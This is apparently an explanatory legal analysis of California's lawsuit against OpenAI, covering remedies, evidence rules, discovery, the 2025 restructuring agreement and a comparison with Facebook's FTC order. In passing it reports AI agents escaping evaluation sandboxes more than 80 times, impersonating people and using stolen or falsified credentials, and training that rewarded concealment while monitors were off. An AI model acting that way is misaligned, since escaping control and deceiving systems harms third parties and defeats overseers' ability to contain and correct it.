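OpenAI's new safety measures could affect California's case even if the lawsuit did not prompt them. The company could argue that a court order is unnecessary because it is already fixing its problems. Attorney General Rob Bonta could respond that OpenAI can drop voluntary measures at any time, and he could cite the company's own warnings about AI as evidence that the danger continues. No judge had ruled on these questions in the case by early December, so the best guide is older decisions about other industries.

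### Which remedies the moves affect

Xinhua lists five things that the state wants from the court:

| Remedy | What a judge would consider | What the moves could change |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction against unlawful practices | Whether OpenAI is likely to repeat them | Something, if the assessors find weak tests or monitors and OpenAI fixes them |
| Order to end the nuisance | Whether OpenAI's testing still endangers other people's computers | Little, because no assessor has a clear assignment to test the sandboxes |
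| Civil penalties | How many violations there were and how serious | Perhaps the amount per violation, but not the number |
| Restitution | What people lost | Nothing |
| Surrender of profits | What OpenAI earned from the violations | Nothing |

The $2,500 penalty per violation is a maximum. The statute requires judges to consider how serious, persistent and wilful the violations were, so a judge might impose a smaller penalty if OpenAI changed its conduct quickly. But the number of violations can affect the total far more than a lower penalty for each one. In California's case over pelvic mesh implants, a judge charged Johnson & Johnson $1,250, half the maximum, for each misleading communication. The company still owed about $302 million after an appeal in 2022, because the courts had counted more than 240,000 such communications.

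An order to end a nuisance can also require the defendant to pay money. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay into a fund to remove lead paint from homes. Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, and a judge who agreed might require OpenAI to pay for that protection as well as improve its testing.

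The assessors' reviews also don't cover some of the alleged failures. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who follow OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the company's acknowledgement that its chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Even if METR finds that those monitors work very well, the same failure could happen again if nobody switches them on. The assessors also won't review decisions like that of OpenAI's responders, who, according to the report, linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required".

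Jakub Pachocki's proposed limit is relevant mainly to future models. In the complaint, the California Attorney General warns about the models OpenAI is developing now, which he describes as drastically more advanced than those on the market. A binding limit would address that concern, but OpenAI has only a proposal to show the judge so far, and Alexandr Wang's essay does not commit the company to anything.

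### Using later precautions to prove fault

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code protects people who make something safer after an accident. If a shop adds a handrail after a customer falls, the customer cannot use the handrail to prove that the shop was negligent. Without this rule, the shop might leave the stairs as they were until the case was over. The section covers precautions that would have made the event less likely if taken earlier, and makes them inadmissible to prove "negligence or culpable conduct".

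METR's review of a large training run fits this description fairly well, because OpenAI traced part of the July behaviour to its training and an earlier review might have caught it. If section 1151 applies, Bonta could not use OpenAI's decision to bring in METR in November to argue that the company must have been careless in July. Pachocki's limit fits the description badly because nobody has adopted it.

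The section is less likely to protect what OpenAI or an assessor writes about the causes of the hack. Under a similar federal rule, some appeals courts have held that a company's analysis of an accident is not itself a precaution. If California's courts took the same view, the state could use a finding that OpenAI's training rewarded concealment, even if it could not use the new training method OpenAI introduced in response.

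Bonta could also argue that section 1151 does not apply to the unfair-competition claim. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence that a manufacturer had switched a vehicle's gearbox housing from aluminium to iron after an accident. It did so because the claim was one of strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. Courts have also described liability under the Unfair Competition Law as strict. The argument is harder to make for the nuisance claim, because Bonta says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and evidence offered to prove that looks more like evidence of culpable conduct. No court has decided either point for OpenAI.

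Even where the section applies, it excludes evidence only when it is offered to prove fault. In *Daggett v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1957), a railway's witness testified that the signals at a crossing were the safest type. The plaintiffs could then show that the railway had replaced them after the accident. If an OpenAI witness called the July sandboxes the best available, the plaintiff could likewise try to show that the company was building more isolated ones by August.

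Section 1151 may matter less in this case than in an ordinary accident claim. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the state seeks penalties. A judge will therefore probably decide that claim, and will hear about OpenAI's new safeguards anyway when considering an injunction. The section would then restrict what the judge may infer from them about what happened in July.

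### When voluntary change defeats an injunction

The Unfair Competition Law lets a court restrain anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. But an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, and California courts generally refuse one if there is no reasonable probability that the defendant will repeat the conduct.

A defendant can sometimes avoid an injunction by changing its behaviour after the government sues. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the government sued a man for sitting on the boards of competing companies, which it said antitrust law forbade. He resigned once the case began. The US Supreme Court held that his resignations did not end the case, because he could have joined the boards again, but it let the trial judge refuse an injunction. It told judges to consider whether the defendant's promise to obey the law is sincere, how effective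 the change is, and how bad the past violations were.

California's courts are also wary of changes that a defendant can undo. In *Marin County Board of Realtors v. Palsson* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a court can still rule on a practice the defendant has stopped if the defendant can resume it at will. In 2016 an appeals court upheld an injunction against the truck rental company U-Haul over a contract term the company said it had stopped enforcing.

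OpenAI's pilot is weak evidence by these standards. Transluce and Apollo could well finish before any trial, and OpenAI has no public obligation to continue after that. The isolated sandboxes and wider monitoring it introduced after July are better evidence because they address how the agents got out. They would be stronger evidence if an outsider had tested them and no agent had escaped for a year.

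The state can point to more than 80 losses of control in response to these changes. If nearly all of them happened before OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, the company could argue that the changes worked. A serious escape afterwards would badly weaken that argument, which is one reason the incident details that OpenAI allegedly withheld are important.

The state could also use OpenAI's public warnings, such as Pachocki's September essay on the limits of current alignment and monitoring. California's hearsay rules generally allow a party's authorised statements as evidence against it, and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist about the company's field may well qualify. Bonta could quote it to show that the danger is likely to return with each new model. OpenAI would reply that Pachocki was describing a problem for the whole industry and proposing a solution.

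Voluntary changes could matter sooner if Bonta asked for a temporary order before trial. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), when a public body sues under a statute that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. OpenAI could rebut that presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. A judge asked to halt some of its training would then have to weigh that harm against any danger that remained under the new safeguards.

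### When a safety promise becomes deceptive

A company's statements about its own conduct can violate the Unfair Competition Law even if they appear outside an advertisement. In the 1990s Nike used press releases and letters to defend conditions in the factories that made its shoes, and Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, alleging that the statements were false. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the statements were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. Consumer protection law could therefore regulate them. The parties settled the next year, so no court decided whether Nike had misled anyone.

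Like Nike's statements, OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and strong sandboxes described how the company worked. Even a true statement can be unlawful if it is likely to mislead. For example, OpenAI might truthfully say that it monitors its agents' reasoning, but a reader would probably not guess that the monitors were off during its most dangerous tests.

Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators employee-like access is a different kind of statement because it was about the future. Companies break promises for many reasons, so the gap between the pledge and the pilot would not be enough to show deception. Emails showing that OpenAI never intended to give such access would be strong evidence, as would a later claim that the pilot had provided it. OpenAI made no such claim in its announcement, and Apollo and Transluce have been open about the limits of their access, so few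 people are likely to think the pilot fulfils the pledge.

The lawsuit also contains a second, more unusual theory of deception. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the state also counts the agents' own tricks as fraudulent acts, including impersonation and the use of stolen or falsified credentials. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law does not settle whether a company engages in a deceptive business practice when an agent it built lies to a computer. Better public statements would not answer this part of the claim.

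A newer California law, SB 53, also prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the state's complaint has only two causes of action, unfair competition and public nuisance, so it makes no separate claim under SB 53.

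The Not For Private Gain report argues that OpenAI could face penalties under SB 53 if it failed to follow its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety policy it published in May 2026 to comply with that law. But the report notes that this policy largely covers models deployed externally, while OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also covers internal ones. An internal research model did most of the hacking in July, so the newer policy's narrower scope might give the state less to enforce.

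### Whether the state could obtain unredacted findings

OpenAI's right to request redactions comes from its agreements with the assessors, which Bonta did not sign. In a California lawsuit, each side can demand relevant, unprivileged documents before trial, including documents that might only lead to usable evidence. Section 1151 would not prevent this, because it only governs how a party may use evidence at trial.

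Transluce's findings may be the easiest for the state to request. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a defendant, will receive them in full, so the state could ask the Foundation for all of them, including the results on internal-only models. The state could also ask OpenAI for any unredacted draft from Apollo, or subpoena an assessor directly, although a subpoena would take longer for an assessor outside California.

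OpenAI would probably object that the reports contain trade secrets. California law protects them unless secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice, and the side that wants them has to explain why it needs them. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), an appeals court refused to make a tyre manufacturer hand over its rubber formulas because the plaintiffs had not shown that they needed them. Bonta would have a better chance of getting a report on whether monitors caught misbehaviour than full instructions for building a model. The judge could also let the state's lawyers and experts read the material while keeping it from competitors.

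Legal privilege could be a stronger obstacle for some documents. If OpenAI's lawyers had commissioned an assessment to prepare for the lawsuit, the company might be able to withhold it. That would be difficult to argue for these assessments because OpenAI presented them as part of its public safety work. Its lawyers' messages about them could still be privileged.

The public would not automatically see whatever the state obtained. If either side relied on a finding at trial, OpenAI would need to show an overriding reason for the court to seal it. The state would learn nothing from the assessors' files about training runs the assessors never saw.

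### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California already had a safety agreement with OpenAI before the hack. In October 2025 Bonta agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring, in return for commitments set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety, these include:

- When dealing with safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
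- The Safety and Security Committee must belong to the nonprofit and have an effective right to approve the commercial company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair must sit only on the nonprofit's board and receive all safety information that goes to the commercial company's board.

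The agreement also requires an annual public report on progress towards OpenAI's mission and quarterly meetings between senior company officials and Bonta's office. Delaware, where OpenAI's commercial company is incorporated, obtained similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, the nonprofit have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board.

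Bonta drew on the same oversight duty in November. Rijo quotes the state describing the Foundation as responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the commercial company. That is almost exactly the wording of the 2025 agreement, which helps explain why the nonprofit is a defendant, but neither cause of action is for breach of the agreement.

A breach claim would be hard to prove from public information. The agreement gives OpenAI a structure for making safety decisions but does not require a particular kind of sandbox or any minimum level of monitoring, so the hack alone does not show a violation. The state would need evidence that directors put profit ahead of safety, or that the company denied the committee its right of approval.

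In September, Not For Private Gain nonetheless rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule about considering only the mission. Its signatories found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff, but they gave credit for testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, that it had formally requested two delays to models. One signatory, Tyler Whitmer, has an interest in the dispute because he is also a lawyer for the four nonprofit groups, led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, that are suing OpenAI and its rivals.

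OpenAI might cite the agreement to argue that Bonta had approved its safety arrangements. When he announced the deal in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had won concessions to ensure "safety will be prioritized". But the agreement reserves both sides' rights in any other litigation, and Bonta relied on OpenAI's information being accurate. Critics had also warned in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the commercial company could end up in charge despite the nonprofit's formal control.

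The agreement is more durable than the pilot because neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Disputes under it go to San Francisco Superior Court, where Bonta has sued. He could bring a separate claim there if documents from this case showed that OpenAI had broken the agreement.

### What a court-ordered assessment could look like

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of breaking an earlier privacy order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order lasting 20 years, which a federal judge approved in 2020. Its rules for outside assessors differ from OpenAI's in several ways:

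| | OpenAI's pilot | Facebook's order |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | OpenAI | Facebook, subject to FTC approval; the FTC can also remove the assessor |
| Length | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Assessments every two years for 20 years |
| Evidence | Material that OpenAI agrees to provide | The assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing |
| Full findings | The Safety and Security Committee, in Transluce's case | A privacy committee of the board, and the FTC |
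| If the company does not cooperate | The assessor can say so publicly | The FTC can seek penalties or a stricter order |

Under Facebook's order, the assessor must not rely primarily on statements or attestations from management. That rule is especially relevant to Apollo, which may need an attestation from OpenAI before it can publish what an employee said. The order also forbids Facebook to mislead the assessor and lets the FTC check compliance by demanding documents as it could in a lawsuit.

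But a legal order does not guarantee a good assessment. Facebook's earlier order, from 2012, also required outside reviews. In 2017 PwC, the accounting firm Facebook paid to do them, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. By then Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million users. The second order was stricter partly because the first had left so much to Facebook and PwC.

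The stricter version gave the FTC more evidence. In 2023 the agency proposed tightening the order again, citing gaps that the new assessor had found in Facebook's privacy programme. Meta disputed the FTC's case. If Transluce found similar gaps at OpenAI, Bonta would have to win access to the findings and then persuade a judge that they justified an order.

A California court could design something comparable, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it issue whatever orders are necessary to prevent further violations. For example, it could require outside tests of the sandboxes before OpenAI runs another dangerous evaluation. If OpenAI intentionally kept violating such an injunction, the statutory fine would be at most $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year, which the company could easily afford. The judge's power to hold OpenAI in contempt or impose stricter terms would matter more.

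The pilot starts now, while a contested court order could take years. Facebook accepted its order in a settlement, and OpenAI could do the same by offering to make its programme binding. To get something close to Facebook's order, Bonta would need the power to reject an assessor, a right to the unredacted reports, and a commitment longer than four months.
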